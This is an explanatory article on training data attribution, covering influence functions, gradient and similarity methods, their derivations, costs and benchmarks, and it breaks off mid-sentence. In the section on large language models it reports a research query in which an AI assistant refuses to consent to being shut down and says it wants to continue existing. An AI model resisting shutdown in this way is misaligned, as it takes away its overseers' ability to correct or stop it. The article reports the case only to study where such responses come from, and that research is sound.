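# Explaining a model's prediction by its training examples: what instance attribution shows and why the retrieved examples are hard to inspect

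## What it means to explain a prediction by its training examples

Instance attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by the data the model was trained on. It scores each training example by its importance to one output, then shows a person the examples with the highest scores. Much of the literature calls it training data attribution, or data attribution. Developers use it mainly for debugging, when they suspect that an error comes from wrong labels, a gap in the data, or an accidental pattern the model learned.

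*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) opens with a hypothetical classifier that sorts tweets into toxic and non-toxic. It labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic, although the tweet is praise. The classifier has wrongly learned to associate toxicity with African American Vernacular English and with exclamation marks, and one of its training tweets is "shut up!". A developer who sees the error wants to know which training tweets led the classifier to it.

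Feature attribution, the more familiar way to explain a prediction, marks the parts of an input, such as words or pixels, that mattered most to the output. On this tweet it might highlight "yo" and the exclamation mark. That helps, but it doesn't explain why an exclamation mark should count as a sign of abuse, because the answer lies outside the tweet. Instance attribution searches the training set instead and might return the example "shut up!".

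Instance attribution returns the whole tweet, so the developer still has to work out that the exclamation mark caused the error, not the rudeness. The exclamation mark is an example of an artifact, a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to learn. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried instance attribution on real tweets, they could not readily spot anything wrong with the retrieved examples by reading them. They proposed combining instance attribution with feature attribution into training-feature attribution, which marks the parts of a retrieved training example that make it important to the prediction.

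### The working vocabulary

A training example is an input paired with the output that the developers want for it, such as the text "shut up!" with the label toxic. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A simple classifier may have a few thousand of them, and a language model many billions. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small. Retraining means doing that again, usually on altered data.

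The query is the input and output that the developer wants explained: here, the tweet "yo! that's sick" together with the label toxic. With that, the leave-one-out effect of a training example has a precise definition. It is the change in the loss on the query when the developer removes that one example and retrains:

$$\text{effect}(z, q) = L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $q$ the query, $\theta$ the parameters after training on the full training set, and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training on that set without $z$.

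Suppose the classifier gives the label toxic a probability of 0.9, a loss of about 0.11. The developer deletes the tweet "shut up!" and retrains, and the probability drops to 0.6, which raises the loss to about 0.51. The leave-one-out effect is this increase of about 0.40. Because it is positive, the tweet supported the prediction. If the probability had gone up instead, the effect would have been negative and the tweet would have opposed the prediction.

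The signs of influence scores often cause confusion, for two reasons. First, the raw score that Koh and Liang (2017) define in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* measures the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, not of removing it, so a positive score means that the example raises the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow the same convention in their review of the method, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, and call such examples harmful. Second, an example can only support or oppose a particular output. The developer is asking about the label "toxic". If she measured the loss against the correct label instead, with only two labels every sign would flip, and the tweets behind the error would appear as "harmful".

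Computing the effect directly takes one retraining for every training example, which is impractical for large datasets. An influence function is a formula that estimates the effect without retraining, and its estimate for one training example and one query is the influence score. The formula uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the gradient on "shut up!" shows which way that tweet pulls them. The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss, which is how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. A single example can move the parameters further where the average training loss is almost flat than where it curves steeply, because the move raises the loss on the rest of the training data less.

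An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input while producing its output. Inputs that the model handles similarly tend to have similar embeddings. Nearest-example retrieval uses this similarity to pick the training examples closest to the query, though it sometimes compares wording instead.

### Changing the prediction and resembling the query

Influence scores and similarity to the query can both be used to rank training examples, but the two rankings support different claims. An influence score estimates how much the model's loss on the query would have changed if the example had been absent from training. A high similarity score means that the trained model represents the example and the query in a similar way. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) states that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence.

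A training example can closely resemble the query and still have contributed little to the prediction, or even have worked against it. Suppose the training set contains a tweet almost identical to the query, and the classifier already gets that tweet right with great confidence. The tweet's loss and gradient are close to zero, so it has very little effect on the parameters, however close its embedding is to the query's. Or suppose the near-identical tweet is labeled non-toxic. It probably pushed the classifier away from the error, but it still comes first in a list that ignores labels.

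Koh and Liang found the reverse, a case in which examples that looked nothing like the query mattered a lot. They took an image classifier called Inception, froze all but the top layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They then picked a fish image that the model classified correctly and looked for the training images that had helped most. Some were dogs that the model represented as very different from the fish, so a search for the nearest examples would have missed them.

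From an accurate influence score, the developer can conclude that removing "shut up!" and retraining in the same way would lower the classifier's confidence that her tweet is toxic. The score doesn't show that the label on "shut up!" is wrong, or which part of the tweet mattered. A small score also doesn't mean that similar tweets have little effect together. If the data contains forty tweets much like "shut up!", deleting one may change almost nothing, while deleting all forty changes the prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines attribution for sets of examples and takes the change in the query's loss when the whole set is removed as the natural ground truth. Many practical methods instead add up the individual scores, which gives wrong results when examples overlap.

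The developer can conclude less from a list of nearest examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that can retrieve training data similar to what it has just produced. The paper says that this shows similarity, not causation, and that a claim of influence would require an estimate of what retraining would have done. Even the claim of similarity requires that the similarity come from the model's own representation. If the developer uses another company's text encoder to compare tweets, she learns which tweets that encoder places close together, and her classifier may place them quite differently.

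Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, complicate this division. They prove that a common similarity score, the inner product of two embeddings, is an exact causal effect, though an artificial one. If the embeddings are held fixed and one small training step raises the model's output on the training example, whatever its label, then the output on the query changes in proportion to the similarity score. This gives similarity methods a clearer meaning than they had before. But nobody trains a classifier by raising its output on every example regardless of label, so the result does not justify treating a list of similar tweets as a list of causes.

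The same paper points out that asking which examples changed a prediction requires specifying a behaviour to measure, an intervention on the training example, and a training process that turns the intervention into a new model. For the tweet, the behaviour could be the loss on the label toxic or that label's logit (its raw score before the classifier computes probabilities). The intervention could be deleting a training tweet or giving it extra weight. The process could be full retraining or a single further training step from the finished model.

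Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Their classifier was simple enough to have a single best set of parameters, so they could compute the effects accurately and rule out estimation error as the cause of any disagreement. Replacing the query's loss with its logit changed the ranking of training examples substantially. Deleting examples and giving them extra weight produced rankings that diverged as the extra weight varied. The ranking from a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the one from re-optimising the model after an infinitesimal change in weight. Two tools can therefore disagree about the tweet without either being wrong, and the developer needs to know what each one measures before deciding which to believe.

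### Where the methods came from

The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad data points can throw off an estimate, and predates its use on neural networks by several decades. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how much the result moves when the data changes slightly. For example, one wildly wrong measurement can move an average by any amount, but it barely moves a median. In the 1970s and 1980s, Cook and other statisticians used the idea to diagnose regression models. Their datasets were tiny by later standards; Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

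Nearest-example retrieval grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the same kind of search to explain models that do not reason from cases. They measured distance with a trained neural network or decision tree, and retrieved the training cases closest to the new one. Their intended application was medicine, where people need to understand the predictions of complex models. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reported that showing only the nearest case had shortcomings, and that its relevance might not be clear to the reader. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of two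 objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the model considers them similar because of their colour when it is using their shape.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. The obstacle had been the Hessian, which is far too large to write down for a network with millions of parameters, and they showed how to get the needed result without forming it. One of their demonstrations closely resembles the developer's problem. They trained a model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

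The model's parameters did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. Influence scores did reveal it. For a child whom the model had misclassified, the scores of the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times larger in magnitude than those of the next most influential patients. A further calculation showed that the "child" feature contributed a significant part of those scores. The result was clear, but the conditions were favorable. Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, the model was a simple one (logistic regression), and each record was a short row of named features. A tweet is harder to inspect because it is not divided into named features such as "exclamation mark", and a web page or a long conversation is harder still.

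### The course of an investigation

The developer with the mislabelled tweet starts by scoring the training examples against the query, by estimated influence or by similarity. She then checks the scores, for instance by removing the top examples, retraining, and seeing whether the prediction changes. This check matters because the theory behind influence functions assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is generally not true of neural networks. Zhu and Cangelosi cite several studies in which the estimates differed from the results of retraining. It is also better to check the scores before reading the examples, because a person who studies twenty tweets for long enough can find some pattern in them even if those tweets had little effect on the prediction.

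Next she reads the retrieved examples and looks for something they share that could have caused the error. If there are too many, or they are too long, she highlights the words that seem most influential or counts which words recur. Finally she repairs the data. Deleting "shut up!" would probably be a mistake, since it is a valid example of a rude tweet. Adding friendly tweets with exclamation marks is more promising, but she will have to retrain the classifier to find out whether it worked.

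## Scoring training examples by their estimated influence

An influence function estimates leave-one-out effects, the changes that would result from removing one training example and retraining the model. Removing an example is the same as reducing its weight in the average training loss to zero. The method uses calculus to find the rate at which the best parameters change when that weight changes slightly, and assumes this rate stays the same all the way to zero.

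### From the leave-one-out effect to a formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula directly from the leave-one-out effect, so a positive score again means that removing the example would raise the query's loss. They start by giving one training example, $z$, an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters for a given value of $\epsilon$ are

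$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \, \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

where $J$ is the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives the model as the developer trained it. Setting it to $-1/n$ cancels the example's own share of that average, which gives the model trained without it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$

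$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Now increase $\epsilon$ slightly from zero. The extra weight adds a little of $\nabla L(z)$ to the left-hand side. The parameters move in response, which changes the gradient of the average loss at a rate set by its Hessian, $H$. The total has to stay at zero, so the two changes cancel:

$$H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta)$$

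Removing the example means changing $\epsilon$ by $-1/n$. Multiplying the rate by that amount gives the estimated shift in the parameters:

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The query's gradient converts a shift in the parameters into a change in the query's loss, which gives the influence score:

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

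Many tools leave out the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every example and so doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying Koh and Liang's score by $-1/n$ gives the score used here.

The derivation needs three assumptions. Training must have reached a true minimum, or the gradient would not be zero. The loss must curve upwards in every direction, because if it is flat in any direction, $H$ has no inverse and the best parameters are not unique. Finally, the removal must be a small enough change for a linear estimate to be accurate. Logistic regression can meet all three. When Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks usually break at least the first two assumptions, and researchers disagree about how accurate the estimates are for them.

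### A worked example with four labels

Suppose a model ignores its input and always predicts a constant, $\theta$. The loss on a label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$, and the training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the labels, so training gives $\theta = 4$. If the query's target is 2, the prediction is too high by 2, and the query's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$.

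The gradient of the loss on a label $y$ is $\theta - y$. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when $\theta$ rises by 1. The influence score of a label is therefore $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 \times (4 - y)$, which is 1.5 for the label 1. Retraining without the label 1 gives $\theta = 5$, the mean of the other three labels. The query's loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3^2 = 4.5$, so the true effect is 2.5.

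| Training label | Gradient at θ = 4 | Estimated change in the query's loss on removal | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates rank the four labels correctly from most helpful to most harmful, but their sizes are wrong for two reasons. The formula divides by four examples although only three remain after a removal, so it gives a shift in $\theta$ of 0.75 for removing the label 1, when the actual shift is 1. It also assumes the query's loss changes linearly with $\theta$, but the loss rises faster the further $\theta$ moves from 2. Both errors become small in a large training set, where removing one example seldom moves the parameters far.

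The label 10 has the largest estimate in absolute size, at −3.0, but removing the label 1 and retraining has a bigger effect. Ranking the labels by the absolute size of their estimates, to find the ones that mattered most in either direction, would therefore put the wrong one first.

The training example labeled 1 is more helpful than the one labeled 2, even though the query's target is 2. The model's prediction is too high, and the example labeled 1 lowers it more. A search for the nearest example would have returned the one labeled 2.

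The method also has a weakness on queries that the model predicts exactly. In the same model, if the target were 4, the query's gradient and all four scores would be zero, even though removing the example labeled 10 would raise the query's loss from 0 to 2.

### Why outliers rise to the top, and what normalising does

The label 10 gets a large score because the model fits it badly. The score is proportional to the training example's gradient, which grows with the error. Koh and Liang show the same thing for logistic regression, where one factor in the score is the probability the model gives to the label that the example doesn't have. If the classifier gets a correctly labeled tweet right with 99% confidence, that factor is 0.01. If the same tweet is mislabeled, the factor is 0.99, and the tweet counts 99 times as much.

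A training example with a huge gradient can get a high influence score on many unrelated queries. This is useful to a developer looking for labelling errors, but it makes individual predictions harder to understand. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reports that the most influential examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and so make poor explanations. It instead picks examples whose influence on the one prediction is large relative to their influence on the model as a whole.

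A common way to get a similar result is to use the cosine, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss curves equally in both directions, so that the Hessian doesn't affect the ranking. The query's gradient is (1, 0), example A's is (1, 0) and example B's is (5, 5). The dot product with the query's gradient is 1 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. B's gradient has a length of about 7.07, so its cosine is about 0.71, while A's is 1, and A ranks first. B's cosine is lower because its gradient has an equally large component in the second direction, where the query's gradient is zero.

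The cosine no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. By the original formula, removing B would still change the query's loss five times as much as removing A, so a developer deciding what to delete should want B at the top of the list. If she wants an example of the kind of text that pushes the model towards this answer, A is probably better. The cosine would be useless with the four labels, because the model in that example has only one parameter, so every gradient points either up or down and each label would score +1 or −1.

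When the Hessian does matter, the usual practice is to correct for curvature by multiplying each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ before taking the cosine. Sindlinger and colleagues used this version to find the ten highest-scoring training sentences for simple facts that their models had learned from Wikipedia. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to normalising, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the text around it is very short.

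### What the practical methods approximate, and what they cost

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They repeated these multiplications until the result settled close to $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$. After that, each training example needs only its own gradient and one dot product. But the repeated multiplication is slow on large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, and that the whole calculation starts again for each new query.

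**Gradient similarity** scores a training example by the dot product or cosine of its gradient with the query's. It omits the Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. It requires the least compute of the gradient methods, one gradient per training example, and needs no preparation.

Leaving out the curvature, which the Hessian measures, can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell the digit 7 from the digit 1 and examined its prediction for a test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 appeared to help. With the Hessian included, many of those 7s were harmful. They looked so unlike the test image that fitting them made the model less confident that the test image was a 7.

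**TracIn** follows the training run instead of analysing its end point. When training takes a step on example $z$, the parameters move by the learning rate $\eta$ times the negative gradient, and the query's loss falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these contributions:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

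The exact version sums over every training step that used $z$, but in practice developers use only a handful of saved checkpoints. The method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. It needs one gradient per training example per checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take ten times as much computation as gradient similarity at the final model.

TracIn's scores can differ from those of an influence function even in the four-label model. Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient on the label 10 is −10 and the query's gradient is −2, so the first step on that label contributes +2 because it moves the prediction up towards the query's target. By the time $\theta$ reaches 4, the label's gradient is −6 and the query's is +2, so another step on the label contributes −1.2. TracIn includes the early positive contribution in the label's score, whereas an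 influence function uses only the trained model and scores the label as harmful.

**Representer points** work at the level of the last layer. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as decomposing a prediction using weighted similarities between learned features. Each training example contributes the similarity between its top-layer embedding and the query's, multiplied by a weight that is larger when the model fits the example poorly. Once the weights are known, scoring takes about as much compute as comparing embeddings. The decomposition holds only if the last layer minimizes a loss with an added penalty on large parameter values. The developer therefore has to refit that layer, and the explanation applies to the refitted model, which may behave a little differently from the original. The method also misses any effect that training examples had on the lower layers.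 That effect could be large, since Grosse and colleagues found influence spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers of a language model with 52 billion parameters.

**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps a compact approximation of the Hessian. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a substitute that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse always exists. It then treats the network's layers as independent, so each has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, the gradient on one token (a word or piece of a word) is the product of two shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these lists are statistically independent of each other and stores the correlations within each in a separate matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs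 and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while the two matrices have a million each.

**EK-FAC** corrects K-FAC by keeping the directions it found but remeasuring how much the gradients vary along each one. Fitting K-FAC takes one pass over training data, and the correction takes another. In a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the EK-FAC matrices take three times as much memory as the layer's own weights. Developers do the fitting only once per model, and each further query then takes little computation. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, saw no clear benefit from the correction and used plain K-FAC.

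The substitute Hessian and the damping also change the quantity being estimated. Grosse and colleagues describe it as the response to a small adjustment of the finished model. The adjustment changes the loss on one example, while a penalty keeps the model's other outputs and its parameters near their current values. The estimate therefore describes changes near the finished model, rather than what would have happened if the model had been trained without the example from the start.

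**TrackStar** is built for very large training sets. It first compresses each gradient by random projection, multiplying it by a random matrix to get a vector with far fewer numbers while roughly preserving dot products. In place of the Hessian, it uses the correlations among the compressed gradients. It mixes correlations from the training data with those from the queries, so that directions common to most queries don't dominate the scores. The final score is a cosine similarity. Fitting takes a single pass over the training gradients, and the compressed gradients are small enough to keep on disk and reuse, which suits a developer with many queries. However, TrackStar approximates the curvature more crudely than K-FAC does, and the compression loses some information too.

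**Unrolling methods** take into account the course of training as well as the final model. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two. MAGIC treats the entire training run as one calculation and differentiates backwards through it, from the query's loss to the weight of each training example. The resulting derivative is exact for that run, but using it to predict the effect of deleting an example is still a linear extrapolation. SOURCE is an approximation that needs less compute. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one.

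MAGIC has to save or recompute the intermediate states of the training run. For a run of length $N$, its original schedule needs computation proportional to $N \log N$ and disk space proportional to $\log N$. Quirke and colleagues added a schedule that reduces the computation to $N$ but increases the disk space to $\sqrt{N}$. Each query also needs its own backward pass, so the computation grows with the number of queries. SOURCE needs a separate curvature estimate for each checkpoint it uses. Both methods require checkpoints from the training run, which many companies don't publish. If only the final weights are available, as with Llama, a developer can apply either method only to fine-tuning she has done herself.

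Methods that use more compute are generally more accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to test how well each method predicted the results. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

A different test gives a less clear ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on text with and without sentences that showed a particular grammatical construction or stated a particular fact. They counted how many of each method's ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction or fact. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The two tests don't conflict, because this one measures whether a method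 finds relevant sentences, while the other measures whether it predicts the effect of removing them. The comparison left out the unrolling methods because they scale poorly to large numbers of queries.

### Influence functions on large language models

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and the score estimated how much a training sequence had raised the probability of that completion. Each training sequence was 512 tokens long, or a few hundred words.

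EK-FAC made the Hessian manageable, but computing the training gradients for the full pretraining corpus would still have cost as much as training the model, millions of dollars. A simple implementation would have repeated that computation for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this expense. In one, they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This took little compute, but it missed any sequence that was related to the query only in meaning.

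The other way was to process many queries at once. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so it can be computed once and reused for hundreds of queries if the query gradients fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients to make them fit, with negligible error in the scores. They could then scan at least 10 million sequences without filtering. That was only a fraction of the corpus, and they say they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found. To save computation, they also restricted the analysis to one type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a language model's parameters.

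The top-ranked training sequences depended heavily on the size of the model. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little else in common with it. One was about the appointment of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the top sequence was a passage of science fiction in which the crew of a spaceship prepare to leave behind a computer named Hal, which seems lonely and asks them for reasons. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert.

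Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, a top sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that secure an elevator, while one for the largest model worked through the average number of friends in a group of four girls. For a piece of search code with meaningless variable names, the smallest model's sequence repeated the letters A, B and C, while the largest model's results included the same algorithm in another programming language. Simple facts were an exception: for a question about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model had top sequences that contained the answer.

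Grosse and colleagues also translated two of their queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences that influenced the English query had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. Despite this apparent abstraction, a training sequence had a significant effect only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion, and reversing the order reduced its influence to nearly zero.

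Grosse and colleagues selected these striking examples from the high-scoring sequences. Some high-scoring sequences got almost all of their influence from a few tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers filtered out the most extreme of these, without knowing whether they were errors in the estimate or real effects. In a few cases, they also passed over a top sequence to show a more interesting one. For the smallest model on the hair-clip problem, they skipped five sequences that just repeated words such as "add". Someone who runs the same method on their own model without this selection will probably see more irrelevant-looking or repetitive sequences.

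The individual scores were also small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. For eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a change of about 10% in the probability. Influence was still unevenly distributed. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of millions of sequences is tens of thousands. The story about Hal is best read as a sample of the kind of text that contributed to the answer, since deleting that one story would have changed very little.

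The study also covered only pretraining. The assistant's answers came from a larger model that had been trained further on human preferences, while Grosse and colleagues analysed smaller models without that training. Their results suggest where the model could have learned a response such as refusing shutdown, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

### Current software

Bergson, an open-source library mainly from the research group EleutherAI, includes K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC, so developers no longer have to write these methods themselves. It can store gradients on disk for reuse, or compute each one, score it and discard it, which saves space but requires recomputing the gradients for new queries. It can also handle behaviour that has no single correct output to measure a loss against. The developer samples several responses to a prompt and has another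 language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour. Bergson then builds a loss from the grades and attributes that loss to training examples.

Liu and colleagues designed their library, dattri-LLM, to fit into a developer's existing training code. It records gradients while the model trains, so the developer doesn't need to rewrite the training loop. To save memory, it stores the two lists of numbers whose product is the gradient whenever they take less memory than the gradient itself. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 128 tokens, it stores about 1 million numbers instead of nearly 17 million. For long texts, the lists are no longer smaller, so the library stores the full gradient.

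In Liu and colleagues' own benchmarks, dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it could process models with 110 billion parameters on four high-end graphics processors. The library also includes a newer method that follows the training run and accounts for AdamW, the optimiser that many language models use. On GPT-2, this method's scores correlated at 0.845 with the effects of leaving out single training sequences, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, and it took less time. The test covered only 50 removed sequences, so this small difference is weak evidence that the method is more accurate than MAGIC.

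Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. For the developer with the mislabelled tweet, that is MAGIC, because her classifier is small, she has only one query, and she can rerun the training herself. If she had hundreds of errors to explain, a store of gradients scored with EK-FAC or TrackStar would make more sense. If she had fine-tuned a large language model, she could reduce the computation by training only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and restricting attribution to those parameters.

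## Retrieving the most similar training examples instead

Most of the methods in the previous section need a gradient for every training example, and many also need an estimate of curvature. Nearest-example retrieval only has to run each training example through the model once and store the embedding. But the closest examples may not be the most influential, as in the four-label model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

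### Measuring similarity

For a classifier, developers usually take the embedding from the last layer before the output, because the prediction depends on the input only through those numbers. The developer with the mislabelled tweet would compute this embedding for every training tweet and for the query, then rank the training tweets by one of three scores:

$$-\|f_q - f_z\|^2 \qquad\quad \frac{f_q \cdot f_z}{\|f_q\|\,\|f_z\|} \qquad\quad f_q \cdot f_z$$

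Here $f_q$ is the query's embedding and $f_z$ is the training example's. The scores are the negative squared Euclidean distance (so that a higher score means closer), the cosine and the dot product.

Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and dot product can each rank a different training example first. Suppose the query's embedding is (3, 4), and training tweets A, B and C have the embeddings (3, 3), (6, 8) and (12, 5). A is the closest by Euclidean distance, at 1 unit away. B is 5 units away but points in the same direction as the query, so it has the highest cosine similarity. C has the highest dot product, 56 against 50 for B and 21 for A, mainly because its embedding is long.

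The dot product favors long embeddings, sometimes enough to outweigh everything else. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each sentence in a training set of film reviews as a query. Euclidean distance and cosine always returned the query sentence first, but the dot product did so less than 1% of the time. Among gradient methods, the cosine of two gradients returned it first about 96% of the time, and their dot product almost never did. The test unfairly favors similarity methods, since any sentence is at distance zero from itself, but it does expose methods that return much the same examples for every query.

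BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, doesn't use the model at all. It scores a training document $d$ by the words it shares with the query:

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\, \frac{n_t}{n_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{d})}$$

Here, $n_t$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document, and $\text{idf}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words. $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{d}$ is the average document length, and $k$ and $b$ are settings. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a match in a long document counts for less than one in a short document. To explain a language model's output, the developer puts both the prompt and the output into the query.

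On the tweet "yo! that's sick", BM25 would give "sick" more weight than "that's". But many BM25 tools discard punctuation, so they would never match on the exclamation mark that caused the error. They would also return the same list for any other classifier that made the same prediction.

People outside the company also can't easily confirm that an example is the nearest one, since, as Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, this is hard to do without access to the whole set it came from. Checking that the example lies within some fixed distance of the query is easier.

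### How similarity compared with gradient methods

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked whether the methods that need a lot of computation were worth using. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that was then a standard basis for text classifiers, on two tasks. For SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the training set had 6,920 examples. For MNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the training set had 10,000 examples.

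The similarity rankings correlated only modestly with the gradient rankings, so the two kinds of method picked different examples. To see which examples mattered more, the researchers took 50 test examples from each task. For each one, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the original prediction changed.

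| Ranking method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Embeddings, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Embeddings, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Embeddings, dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
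| Influence function, cosine | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradients, dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradients, cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

Neither family of methods did better overall. Similarity did better on MNLI with 50 examples removed, and most gradient methods did better with 500 removed. On SST-2, removing the 50 nearest examples by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random, but removing 500 lowered the probability by more than half. The results of random removal varied by about 0.02, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

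The contest was narrower than it looks. To save computation, the gradient methods in the table used only the parameters of BERT's last layer. For those parameters, the dot product of two gradients has a simple form:

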